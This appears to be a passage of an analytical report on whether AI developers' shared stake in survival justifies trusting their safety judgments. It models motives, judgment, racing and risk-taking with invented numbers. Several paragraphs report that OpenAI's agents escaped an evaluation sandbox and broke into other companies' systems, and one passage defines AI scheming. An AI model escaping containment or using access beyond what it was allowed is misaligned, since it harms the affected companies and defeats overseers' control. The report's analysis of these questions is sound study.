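# Shared fate and trust in alignment researchers: why a stake in survival vouches for motives but not for judgment

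## The shared-fate argument and the two kinds of trust it combines

The shared-fate argument is a reason people give for trusting those who build or study advanced artificial intelligence. If AI killed humanity, its makers would die along with everyone else, a fact this report calls *shared fate*. They could not escape or collect a reward afterwards. According to the argument, they therefore have every reason to be careful, and the public can rely on them when they say a system is safe. Most of the difficulty with this argument is that people can easily go from believing that the makers want a safe outcome to believing that the makers are right when they say they have one.

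*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers, or humanity, intend. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people at almost any mental task, and most scenarios in which AI kills everyone involve an unaligned superintelligence. *Alignment pessimists* think that present methods will very probably fail on AI much smarter than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the best known of them, and the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a fair summary of their view. An *AI research assistant* is an AI system that does some or all of the work of alignment research, so a human researcher's opinion about the next system may rest partly on an AI's work.

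### How people make the argument

The plainest versions of the argument appear in online debates about AI risk. In one forum exchange, a critic complained that the heads of the AI companies answer to nobody for the danger they create. A defender replied that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, both have families, that no amount of money would save them, and that their companies employ a couple of thousand other people who presumably also want to live. The defender compared the situation to a king who wants to vaccinate all his people by a new method, which some of them fear will kill them. The king takes the same injection, so if he got the chemistry wrong, he dies too. The defender called this an accountability mechanism and thought it stronger than any promise to debate critics in public.

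It's a good comparison because the king's injection proves only that he believes in the vaccine. Whether the vaccine works depends on its chemistry, and the king's sincerity won't make a bad recipe any less deadly.

Company heads put the point less bluntly. At a conference in San Francisco on 15 September 2026, Altman said that the world should trust AI companies to do the right thing, partly because "we feel the magnitude of this", according to MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI boss says world 'right to be afraid'*. That is a claim about motives. He also said that he was "very confident in our company's and industry's ability to do this safely", which is a claim about competence and needs separate support. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote afterwards that every AI lab has both the ability and the incentive to make its systems safe. In the remarks MyJoyOnline quotes, he argued that labs that neglect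 alignment will fall behind and that labs whose models cause harm face liability. Both reasons concern incentive, and he gave none for believing that labs have the ability.

Others accept that AI developers share everyone's fate and are still alarmed. One forum post argues that the people running AI companies would die with everyone else in the bad outcome and share the same utopia in the good one, so they have nothing to gain from the bad one. It concludes that the people now increasing the danger are confused rather than evil, and that the task is to explain their mistake to them rather than to defeat them. A defender of the companies would accept nearly all of this but disagree about whether the people in charge have *judged* the danger correctly. The fact that those people would die too doesn't help settle that disagreement.

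Yudkowsky and Soares take up the objection in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They ask why anyone is trying to build superintelligence if doing so kills everyone, since "if everyone dies, they die too". One cynical answer they consider is that an engineer may think the world is probably finished whatever one engineer does, and so may as well take the salary. They see some truth in this but think it is overdone as an explanation of most labs. They put more weight on ordinary human error, such as optimism about a pet idea and gradually getting used to enormous risks. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the same site, they doubt that any team could build a superintelligence without catastrophe using anything like modern methods, in which case even a team with good motives would fail.

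David Krueger, an AI researcher who thinks governments should stop the race to build such systems, made a similar point to a Canadian parliamentary committee. In his testimony, published on openparliament.ca, he describes company heads as desperate people who are a few years away from building something that frightens them. He says they would like someone to step in and defuse the race, but generally don't believe that anyone can. "I think that's the mistake", he told the committee. He, too, objects to a belief the company heads hold, while taking their fear to be real.

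### Motivational trust and epistemic trust

Scholars of trust had pulled these questions apart long before anyone asked them about AI companies. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. They then ask what makes a party trustworthy, and settle on three characteristics:

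- *Ability*: the skills and competencies that give someone influence within a particular domain.
- *Benevolence*: how far the party wants to do you good, aside from an egocentric profit motive.
- *Integrity*: whether the party sticks to a set of principles that you find acceptable.

Each of these can vary independently. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a junior employee deciding whether to trust a possible mentor. The mentor may know the company well but not care what happens to the junior. Someone who cares a great deal, but doesn't know who in the organization should hear about what, can seriously harm the junior's career while trying to help. So good intentions can't substitute for ability, and people with power over you may harm you even when they mean well.

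They also stress that ability is specific to a domain. Colleagues may trust someone with technical analysis but not with making first contact with an important customer. Researchers at the leading AI companies are plainly very able at building powerful systems, and an outsider who sees this may assume they can also tell whether such a system is safe. The two abilities may go together, but success at the first is weak evidence of the second.

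The idea is older than management theory. As Mayer and colleagues recount, Yale psychologists proposed in 1953 that a speaker's credibility depends on expertise and on whether the speaker has a motive to lie. Aristotle's *Rhetoric* similarly lists intelligence, character and goodwill.

Philosophers draw the same distinction between competence and willingness, though nearly all their disagreement is about willingness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* lists three requirements for trusting someone to do something. You must be open to betrayal by them, rely on them to be competent to do it, and rely on them to be willing to do it. Annette Baier held that trust means relying on another person's *goodwill*, which is why we feel betrayed when someone we trusted lets us down but merely disappointed when an alarm clock breaks. Karen Jones, who developed a goodwill theory and later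 gave it up, pointed out that the competence we count on can include moral skill, such as knowing what honesty or care demands. Katherine Hawley described trust as reliance plus some extra factor, and sorted theories by whether they take that factor to be a motive. Competence remains a separate requirement however that dispute is resolved.

Among philosophers, Russell Hardin comes closest to the shared-fate argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his account, I can trust you when you want our relationship to continue and so have a self-interested reason to count my interests among your own. The shared-fate argument also relies on self-interest, but in a common outcome rather than a relationship. Critics of Hardin reply that self-interest may cover only some of what the trusting person cares about. They imagine an employer who treats the women on his staff well solely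 because he likes to daydream about them. He is reliable up to a point, but the women would not trust him if they knew his motive. The parallel worry about AI researchers is that their stake covers only the disasters that would reach them personally.

Shared fate may not offer trust in the strict sense. Mayer and colleagues note that if someone's motives clearly lead them to act as you would wish, "there can be cooperation without trust". Baier would presumably call this mere reliance. This is mostly an advantage for someone deciding whether to believe a safety verdict, because they only have to suppose that Altman and Amodei would rather not die and don't need to know whether either is a kind person.

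So it makes sense to use a looser notion than benevolence or goodwill. *Motivational trust* is confidence that someone wants the outcome you want and isn't trying to mislead you. It includes benevolence and integrity, but it can also rest on self-interest alone. *Epistemic trust* is confidence that someone's judgment on a question is likely to be correct. It corresponds to ability, here the ability to judge whether AI systems are safe.

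Distrust divides in the same way. D'Cruz (2020) observes that distrust can come from doubts about someone's will, integrity or competence, and that distrust based on competence may be limited to one area of expertise. A pessimist can therefore refuse to accept a researcher's verdict on superintelligence and still think the researcher is honest, decent and excellent at everything else. The same distinction applies to AI research assistants, whose failures of motive are usually called *scheming* (pursuing a hidden aim) and whose failures of quality are sometimes called *slop* (work that looks good but is wrong or empty).

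### The missing premise

With the two kinds of trust in hand, the argument is easier to lay out.

1. If people run an AI system that is unsafe in the relevant way, the researcher who worked on it dies with everyone else.
2. The researcher knows this and wants to live.
3. So the researcher wants the system to be safe, and would not knowingly call an unsafe system safe.
4. The researcher calls the system safe.
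5. So the system is safe.

The claim that researchers know about the danger has decent support. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, report that a researcher who had just left Anthropic said the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues against the suspicion that such warnings are marketing, noting that the company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power at 10% or more. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere and that people with nothing to sell share it. Fearing the outcome doesn't always lead people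 to want safety above all, but this section assumes for now that it does.

Even then, the premises establish only that the researcher *sincerely believes* the system is safe. To conclude that the system is in fact safe, the argument needs a further premise, something like "when a researcher of this kind sincerely believes that a system is safe, it usually is." That is a claim about competence, and nothing in the list above supports it. The premises about wanting to live would be just as true of a frightened, honest person picked at random from the street.

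Fear of death may make people check their work more carefully, though whether they judge better under such stakes is a matter for evidence. Extra checking helps only if the checks can find the fault. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about present methods, a terrified researcher may run every available test three times and still learn nothing about whether the AI is safe.

The forum defender's point about a couple of thousand employees is a good argument against a secret plan to risk everyone's lives, since so many people would have to be in on it. It is a much weaker argument against error. If all of those employees rely on the same tests, and the tests miss a problem, they will all miss it.

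The companies' own promises depend on the competence premise. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI will not put the world in harm's way, and that it should not train or deploy a model without a credible *safety case*. A safety case is a reasoned argument that developers can control and monitor the model and that it acts as people intend, and somebody has to judge whether that argument is sound. At the San Francisco conference, Altman said that if companies could not keep safety ahead of capabilities they would "slow down or stop". Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, similarly told the same audience to go as fast as they can, and to pause if they ever feel that the institution is not in control. These rules are sensible for leaders who notice the danger in time, but a leader who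 wrongly feels in control will see no reason to pause, however much that leader wants to live.

Some of the people concerned seem to know this. In the same interview, Altman said OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call came during an evaluation, when an AI system escaped its *sandbox* (the closed environment that was supposed to contain it) and got into another company's system. That could happen without bad intentions at OpenAI, simply because people relied on a barrier that didn't hold. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei says he hadn't fully appreciated what such fast progress would be like, and he offers outside evaluators permanent "employee-like" access to Anthropic's models, similar to a food inspector's access. LBC's *'You can trust us', Open AI boss Sam Altman insists* reports that his co-founder Jack Clark called for a safety framework so that "we don't roll the dice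 on some kind of accident", which is a worry even when the people in charge mean well.

### How much good motives are worth

A small calculation shows how the two kinds of trust combine. Suppose that an AI system is in fact unsafe, and that a researcher has to say whether it is safe. A *false safe verdict* is a judgment that a system is safe when it isn't. The researcher can arrive at one through bad motives or through honest error, so the chance of a false safe verdict is

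m × d + (1 − m) × e

where

- m is the chance that the researcher has bad motives,
- d is the chance that a badly motivated researcher calls the unsafe system safe, and
- e is the chance that a well-meaning researcher calls it safe by mistake.

The left-hand term covers bad motives and the right-hand term covers honest error. In motivated reasoning, people weigh evidence to reach a conclusion they want, usually without noticing. This belongs in e because the researcher still wants a safe outcome and isn't lying.

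The numbers in this example are invented to show how the formula behaves, and nobody has measured the real values. If m is 0.2, meaning one researcher in five has bad motives, and d is 0.5 and e is 0.3, then the chance of a false safe verdict is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34. If shared fate removed every bad motive, m would be zero and the chance would fall to 0.30, a drop of four percentage points.

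If well-meaning researchers were better judges, with e at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the chance would start at 0.18, and perfect motives would lower it to 0.10. Good motives therefore help more when judgment is good, because well-meaning researchers then make fewer mistakes. From the original starting point of 0.34, perfecting motives alone lowers the chance to 0.30, while improving judgment to e = 0.1 lowers it to 0.18, even with one researcher in five still badly motivated.

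An outsider who hears "it's safe" wants to know something slightly different, which is the chance that the system is unsafe anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer, but it requires two more numbers. These are how likely the system was to be unsafe before anyone spoke, and how often researchers call a safe system safe. Suppose they are 50% and 90% (also invented). Then out of 200 systems, 100 are unsafe and 100 are safe. With the original numbers, researchers call 34 of the unsafe systems and 90 of the safe ones safe. Of the 124 systems called safe, 34 are unsafe, or about 27%. With perfect motives, it's 30 out of 120, or 25%.

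| Motives and judgment (invented numbers) | Chance of a false safe verdict on an unsafe system | Chance that a system is unsafe after a safe verdict |
|---|---|---|
| m = 0.2, e = 0.3 | 0.34 | about 27% |
| m = 0, e = 0.3 | 0.30 | 25% |
| m = 0.2, e = 0.1 | 0.18 | about 17% |
| m = 0, e = 0.1 | 0.10 | 10% |

In the top row, hearing the verdict lowered the outsider's probability of "unsafe" from 50% to 27%, and certainty about the researcher's motives lowered it by another two points. A more pessimistic outsider, starting at 90%, would go to about 77% on hearing the verdict and to 75% on learning that the researcher's motives were perfect.

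Different numbers could make shared fate look much better. Removing all bad motives lowers the chance of a false safe verdict by m × (d − e), where m is the share of researchers with bad motives, d is how often they pass an unsafe system, and e is how often well-meaning researchers do. Suppose that most researchers were willing to gamble with everyone's lives and lie about it, with m at 0.6 and d at 0.9, while the well-meaning minority judged well, with e at 0.1. Removing the bad motives would then cut the chance of a false safe verdict from 0.58 to 0.10. But if the problem is so hard that well-meaning researchers pass unsafe systems as often as dishonest ones do, then d − e is zero and removing bad motives makes no difference. Alignment pessimists think that superintelligence is close to this second case. Shared fate would be most valuable to someone who strongly distrusts the companies'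 motives and thinks the technical problem is fairly easy, provided that the prospect of dying does remove the bad motives.

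## Checking motives: what the prospect of dying with everyone else secures

Shared fate improves a researcher's motives only if the prospect of dying affects what the researcher decides to do. For someone who cares about nobody else, that takes four things:

- They think their own choice makes a difference to whether the catastrophe happens.
- They would rather survive than gamble on some larger prize.
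- No private gain outweighs the risk to their life.
- They believe the danger is real.

One comparison covers all four. Suppose that a selfish engineer at an AI company is deciding whether to insist on an extra month of tests. Insisting is worthwhile for the engineer if

b × L > c

where b is how much the engineer believes the tests would lower the chance of catastrophe, L is how much the engineer values staying alive, and c is what insisting would cost the engineer personally.

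Economists estimate L from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) takes a typical figure of around $10 million for a 40-year-old American. If the engineer thinks that insisting would lower the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand (an invented number), then insisting is worth 0.0001 × $10 million, or $1,000, to them. Plenty of people would give up $1,000 to avoid an argument with their boss, so even an engineer who believes in the danger and wants to live has very little selfish reason to speak up.

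### Someone else will build it anyway

In the comparison above, b is close to zero for the cynical engineer on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, who takes the salary because they think the world is probably finished anyway. Since this engineer thinks Google would destroy the world even if OpenAI shut down, it hardly matters how much the engineer wants to live.

Yudkowsky and Soares give Elon Musk as a documented example. He had warned that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and they quote him saying in June 2025 that he had been "dragging [his] feet" because he didn't want to make *Terminator* real. He then concluded that it was happening whether or not he took part, and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator.

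The head of a leading company has more influence than an engineer, but also has rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their position as a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both held back. Whether this description fits depends on how much the players value winning the race compared with their lives.

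In this example with invented numbers, the heads of two companies each value staying alive at 100 and winning the race at a further 20. The chance of extinction is 20% if both race, 18% if only one does, and 5% if both slow down. Each has an even chance of winning if they make the same choice, but if only one slows down, the other wins. When both race, each can expect 80% of 110, or 88. The table gives the other results, along with those for a prize worth 60 instead of 20.

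| Prize and rival's choice | Value of slowing down | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|
| Winning worth 20, rival races | 82 | 88 |
| Winning worth 20, rival slows down | 104.5 | 98.4 |
| Winning worth 60, rival races | 82 | 104 |
| Winning worth 60, rival slows down | 123.5 | 131.2 |

With the smaller prize, each player does best to match the rival, racing if the rival races and slowing down if the rival slows down. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player will cooperate if sure that the other will too. With the larger prize, racing is better whatever the rival does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The switch happens when winning is worth about 38% as much as staying alive. So shared fate can make an agreement to slow down much easier to keep, at least among people who value their lives well above the prize, but it gives them little reason to slow down alone.

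Someone who thinks their choices matter a great deal may also decide to race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and he rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In the earlier *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anyone who believes both claims has a reason to be at the front, on the grounds that a careful builder there is better than a careless one.

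Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this kind of reasoning really motivates people, at least when the rival is China. They say people didn't give this reason when OpenAI began, and they argue that anyone who thought both outcomes terrible would at least raise the idea of an international treaty. That is a fair test, and many employees partly passed it in 2026.

### People who would accept the bad outcome

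Some people might see the catastrophe coming, think they could prevent it, and still not care enough about avoiding it. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Musk as saying that AI will most likely be good, but that he has somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it won't be. Even then, he said, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen." Someone who feels this way counts witnessing the arrival of superintelligence as part of the reward.

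Others have suggested that AI might be a worthy successor to humanity. In an account that Yudkowsky and Soares reproduce, the Google co-founder Larry Page told Musk that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page reportedly called him a "specieist", someone who favors humans over digital life. This is a secondhand report of a private quarrel, so it's weak evidence of what Page would say on reflection. There is more direct evidence of the views of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of *reinforcement learning* (training an AI system by rewarding it for what it does). He asked his listeners to imagine that AI systems take over and kill everyone, and then asked, "is it so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life"?

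Yudkowsky and Soares think both men wrongly assume that greater intelligence brings greater goodness. They also say such views are rare in the industry. Shared fate won't motivate someone who holds them to prevent extinction, but that person isn't necessarily dishonest. Sutton is, if anything, unusually frank. A researcher who thought extinction was acceptable might well say so rather than claim that a dangerous system was safe.

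### The gamble for a much longer life

A selfish person who badly wants to live might accept a large risk of dying if the reward is more life. Many people hope that superintelligence would cure aging. Suppose that someone with 40 years left could have 400 if it goes well and would die at once if it goes badly. If they value life simply by the number of years, the gamble is worth taking when

(1 − x) × 400 > 40

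where x is the chance of dying. They should accept any risk below 90%.

Most people probably don't value their four-hundredth year as much as their next one. One way to allow for this is to let the value of a life grow with the square root of its length, so that living four times as long is only twice as good. The comparison is then between (1 − x) × 20 and about 6.3, and the limit falls to about 68%. A person with no wish to die could still take that risk, which is horrifying when everyone's lives are at stake.

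Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote an influential early book on superintelligence, works through a more detailed version in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live roughly 1,400 years on average. Under these assumptions, building superintelligence raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. This limit depends heavily on how many years superintelligence would add. If it added only 20, the limit would be 33%.

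Those figures compare building superintelligence now with never building it. Bostrom's next model adds the option of waiting to make it safer first. Waiting lets safety work reduce the risk, but some people die of other causes in the meantime. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, then under Bostrom's formula the best time to launch, for someone with 40 years left, is when the chance of extinction has fallen to about 19%. Another year's work would then lower the risk by about two percentage points, which is roughly offset by the person's 2.5% or so chance of dying of something else while waiting.

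The best moment to launch differs from person to person. By the same formula, someone with ten years left should want to launch when the risk is 48%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls to 13%. So even people who share a fate and care only about survival can disagree about how much risk to take. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick should generally prefer an earlier date than the young and healthy.

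He then adds more realistic assumptions. The best date usually moves later if people care less about the distant future, and it moves earlier if life after superintelligence is much better as well as longer. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and accounting for this makes the model's recommendations more cautious. In many versions, the best plan is to move quickly until the technology exists and then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. He says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

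Jones, an economist at Stanford, approaches the same question through economic growth. He imagines a planner who wants the best for everyone and must decide whether to use an AI that would raise living standards by 10% a year but carries some risk of extinction. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists often use *log utility*, in which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. With log utility and a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. People end up 55 times richer if they survive, but the chance of extinction over that period is one in three. If the risk is 2% a year, the planner never starts. Jones says both risk figures are made up.

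In a second model, the risk comes all at once when the planner turns the AI on. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that the planner would accept. The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 2 or 3, there is a limit to how good life can get, however rich people become. In the middle column, AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

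| Value of extra consumption | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly (γ = 1.01, close to log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| Falls faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| Falls faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In the bottom row, infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 2.6%, but a longer life raises the limit to 26.5%. As Jones explains, a lower death rate and a risk of extinction are "in the same units", so the benefit doesn't shrink as people get richer. A rich person therefore has far better reason to risk their life for the hope of living much longer than for money alone.

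Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out the possibility of waiting for safer systems. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends Jones's model to include decisions about when to pause. Houlden later found an error in the code, and in the corrected version pausing is the best choice in some cases.

The replies to Bostrom have been sharper. Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old Swedish mathematician, says he worries about whether he will reach 65 or die in an AI catastrophe first. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for rushing ahead, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one reader accepted that the calculation might be technically correct but accused it of "assuming away almost all moral and practical problems". The reader pointed out that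 people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed, and said he wasn't claiming that his narrow viewpoint was the right one overall.

That objection is strong against using the paper to set policy, but much weaker here, because people offer shared fate as a reason to trust researchers without knowing whether they are good people. If we can rely only on their self-interest, a calculation based on self-interest is the right one to check. Binder (2021) reached a similar conclusion with a different model in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. He found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

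The gamble weakens one step of the shared-fate argument, the inference that a researcher who wants a safe system would not knowingly call an unsafe one safe. Someone who would launch at a 19% risk still wants a safe system, and would prefer a 5% risk to a 19% one. But suppose the public would refuse any risk above 1%. If the risk is between 1% and 19%, the researcher wants to launch and the public would refuse if it knew the risk, so the researcher has a motive to understate it.

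There's little evidence that any AI developer reasons like this. Some do care a great deal about curing disease. Amodei writes that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He mentions both as reasons for urgency, but the same essay goes on to argue for slowing down.

### A shared death and private rewards

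If a company succeeds, its founders and employees receive far more of the money, power and fame than anyone else. If it fails in the way the pessimists fear, they die along with everyone else. Bostrom mentions that people who take part in a successful launch may gain disproportionate "profits and glory", but he leaves this out of his models.

The money is already substantial. Guggenheim (2026) wrote in *AI & Tech Brief* in July that OpenAI and Anthropic employees, including many "soon-to-be billionaires and decamillionaires", were looking for good causes to support. Plans to give money away suggest good character, but they are also another reason to want the company to succeed. Much of the money also comes early, so an engineer who expects a catastrophe in ten years can enjoy the salary until then. The cynics whom Yudkowsky and Soares describe say much the same.

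A selfish person's stake is also much too small. The engineer in the first example could lower the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand, which was worth $1,000 to the engineer. With eight billion people alive, that reduction saves 800,000 lives on average, but a purely selfish engineer counts only the risk to their own life. Jones builds this self-interest into his model, which treats a 10% chance of extinction the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces a 10% chance of dying in either case. He adds that many people don't feel the two are equivalent and would want to be more careful about extinction.

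Engineers have families and friends they care about, and nearly all engineers would be appalled at the thought of killing strangers. These feelings probably do more to make AI researchers careful than fear for their own lives does. But shared fate is no evidence that a researcher has such goodwill, since a completely heartless researcher would die in the catastrophe too.

### What AI developers did in 2026

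Several events in 2026 suggest that many people building AI take the danger seriously. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers warn of "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and say that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore ask for an international effort to find ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

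One would expect this from people in the assurance game, who would slow down if they were sure others would too. It also partly meets the test that Yudkowsky and Soares set, since the signers raised the idea of international coordination instead of treating the race as inevitable. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that no individual actor is willing to stop alone, so "to survive we must coordinate to slow down".

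Senior people signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to a count that Mowshowitz quotes, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, as did 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and are presumably rough. Mowshowitz thinks the organizers concentrated on prominent people, so the low percentages don't mean that everyone else is unconcerned.

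The signers also disagreed with one another. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Another signer, who works at OpenAI and posts as @viemccoy, opposes stopping and promised to make sure that any pause doesn't last forever, partly for the sake of "eliminating death and disease". This signer wants more caution even with the prospect of a longer life in mind.

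Nate Soares thought the letter was far too soft. He pointed out that "emerging risks" could mean AI models that break into other companies' computers or AI that replaces humanity, and that a reader could think only of the break-ins. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous, but thinks this was the right choice because it persuaded more people to sign. The ambiguity also makes the letter less useful as evidence about motives, because you can't tell from a signature whether the signer fears for their own life or is worried about the next security breach.

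Signing a letter is easy, and this one didn't commit anyone to slowing down. Pausing training is harder. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox in July and broke into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training its models, Axios reports. The pause is better evidence than the letter that fear of a disaster can change what a company does. But a company might also pause after such an incident to avoid lawsuits or angry customers, and OpenAI would have had those reasons even if nobody there had been afraid of dying.

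Then in September, Amodei called on the industry to improve AI more slowly, though not to stop training models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that even "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. The only step Anthropic took on its own was to let in outside evaluators. The slowdown would need other companies to join.

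Critics pointed out that Amodei had other reasons to want a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead may benefit if everyone slows down at once. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, says that readings of the essay range from a marketing ploy before the share sale to a proposal that is nowhere near enough. Alberto takes Amodei's worries at face value, and Karpf grants for argument's sake that they are genuine. The essay can be both sincere and good for business, in which case it is little evidence of what Amodei would do if safety were bad for business.

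Altman and Musk both supported the call. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. Delaying public release would not prevent a system from escaping during a test inside the company, as OpenAI's agents had done two months earlier.

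Together, these events make it hard to believe that AI developers are indifferent to disaster. They are much weaker evidence that anyone would give up a lead to prevent one, and they can't show whether developers would recognize a dangerous system if they had one. A Google DeepMind employee who signed the letter as Xerxes described this problem, writing that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but can't yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

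### Believing the danger and feeling it

People can say that AI might kill everyone without fully taking in that "everyone" includes them. Yudkowsky described this in a 2006 essay on cognitive biases and global risks, which he and Soares quote at length. He had noticed that people who would never hurt a child would hear about a threat to all of humanity and ask whether the species deserved to survive. They would be horrified if a doctor told them that their own child had cancer, yet they would "discuss the extinction of humanity with perfect calm".

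Yudkowsky's explanation is that people react to descriptions of events, not to everything the events would involve. Human extinction would include your own death and the deaths of your family and friends, but the phrase "human extinction" may not bring any of them to mind. He bases this on his own conversations, not on an experiment. If he is right, the shared-fate argument has a serious problem, because a researcher may know that extinction would include their own death, and think about the risk for years, without feeling any of the fear that is supposed to keep them careful.

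Yudkowsky and Soares see the same calm in the AI industry. They quote Amodei as putting the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at between 10% and 25%, and then remarking that this leaves a 75% to 90% chance that everything goes fine. They compare this with structural engineers, who generally aim for less than a 1-in-100,000 chance that a bridge will seriously fail over fifty years. Even the lower end of Amodei's range is 10,000 times that limit. They suspect that many executives who talk this way have never really imagined such a catastrophe happening.

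They may be right, but Amodei's calm could have other causes. A risk of 10% to 25% is far below Bostrom's 97%, so someone who had thought hard about the gamble and accepted it might sound just as relaxed. So might someone who was sure that rivals would build the same thing less carefully. An outsider who hears only the number and the tone of voice can't tell which explanation is correct, and a more vivid sense of the danger would be likely to help only if they are right.

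Altman may be an example of such a change. Before he co-founded OpenAI, he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares find no grief or horror in that remark. He later called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said that it forced the pause. Amodei describes a less emotional change. He writes that "over the last few months" he became convinced that investing in safety wasn't enough and that AI had to advance more slowly.

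An AI catastrophe would have killed both men in 2025 or in 2026. Their stake in survival stayed the same, but their estimate of the danger, or how strongly they felt it, changed. Shared fate therefore motivates care only as far as a person believes in the danger. Suppose two engineers want equally to live, and a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. For an engineer who puts that risk at 50%, the precaution adds five percentage points to the chance of survival, worth $500,000 at Jones's figure. For an engineer who puts it at 1%, the same precaution is worth $10,000. If the true risk is 50%, the second engineer will skip precautions that the first would insist on, without any bad intentions. An outsider therefore can't know how careful either engineer will be without knowing how well they have judged the danger.

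## Checking competence: whether people judge better when their own lives are at stake

Suppose a researcher believes AI could kill everyone, badly wants to live, and isn't tempted by any gamble or private reward. The only remaining worry is honest error, which is e in the formula for false safe verdicts. People who rely on shared fate often assume that fear of dying lowers e too. That seems natural, since most of us would inspect a bridge more carefully if we had to be the first to drive over it. Economists and psychologists have tested whether people are more likely to get an answer right when they care more about it, though with money at stake instead of lives.

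### What larger stakes change in experiments

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, offered 1,236 university students in Nairobi bonuses for avoiding four well-known errors. They chose problems with objectively correct answers:

- *Base-rate neglect* means ignoring how common something is. In one problem, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. Students had to estimate the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. Out of 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer test positive, as do about 95 of the 990 without it, so the answer is 8 in 103, or about 7.8%. Most people guess far too high.
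- *Anchoring* means letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Each student used their phone number and year of birth to produce an arbitrary number near 20 or near 80. They then said whether, for example, light takes more or fewer minutes than that to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and gave their own estimate.
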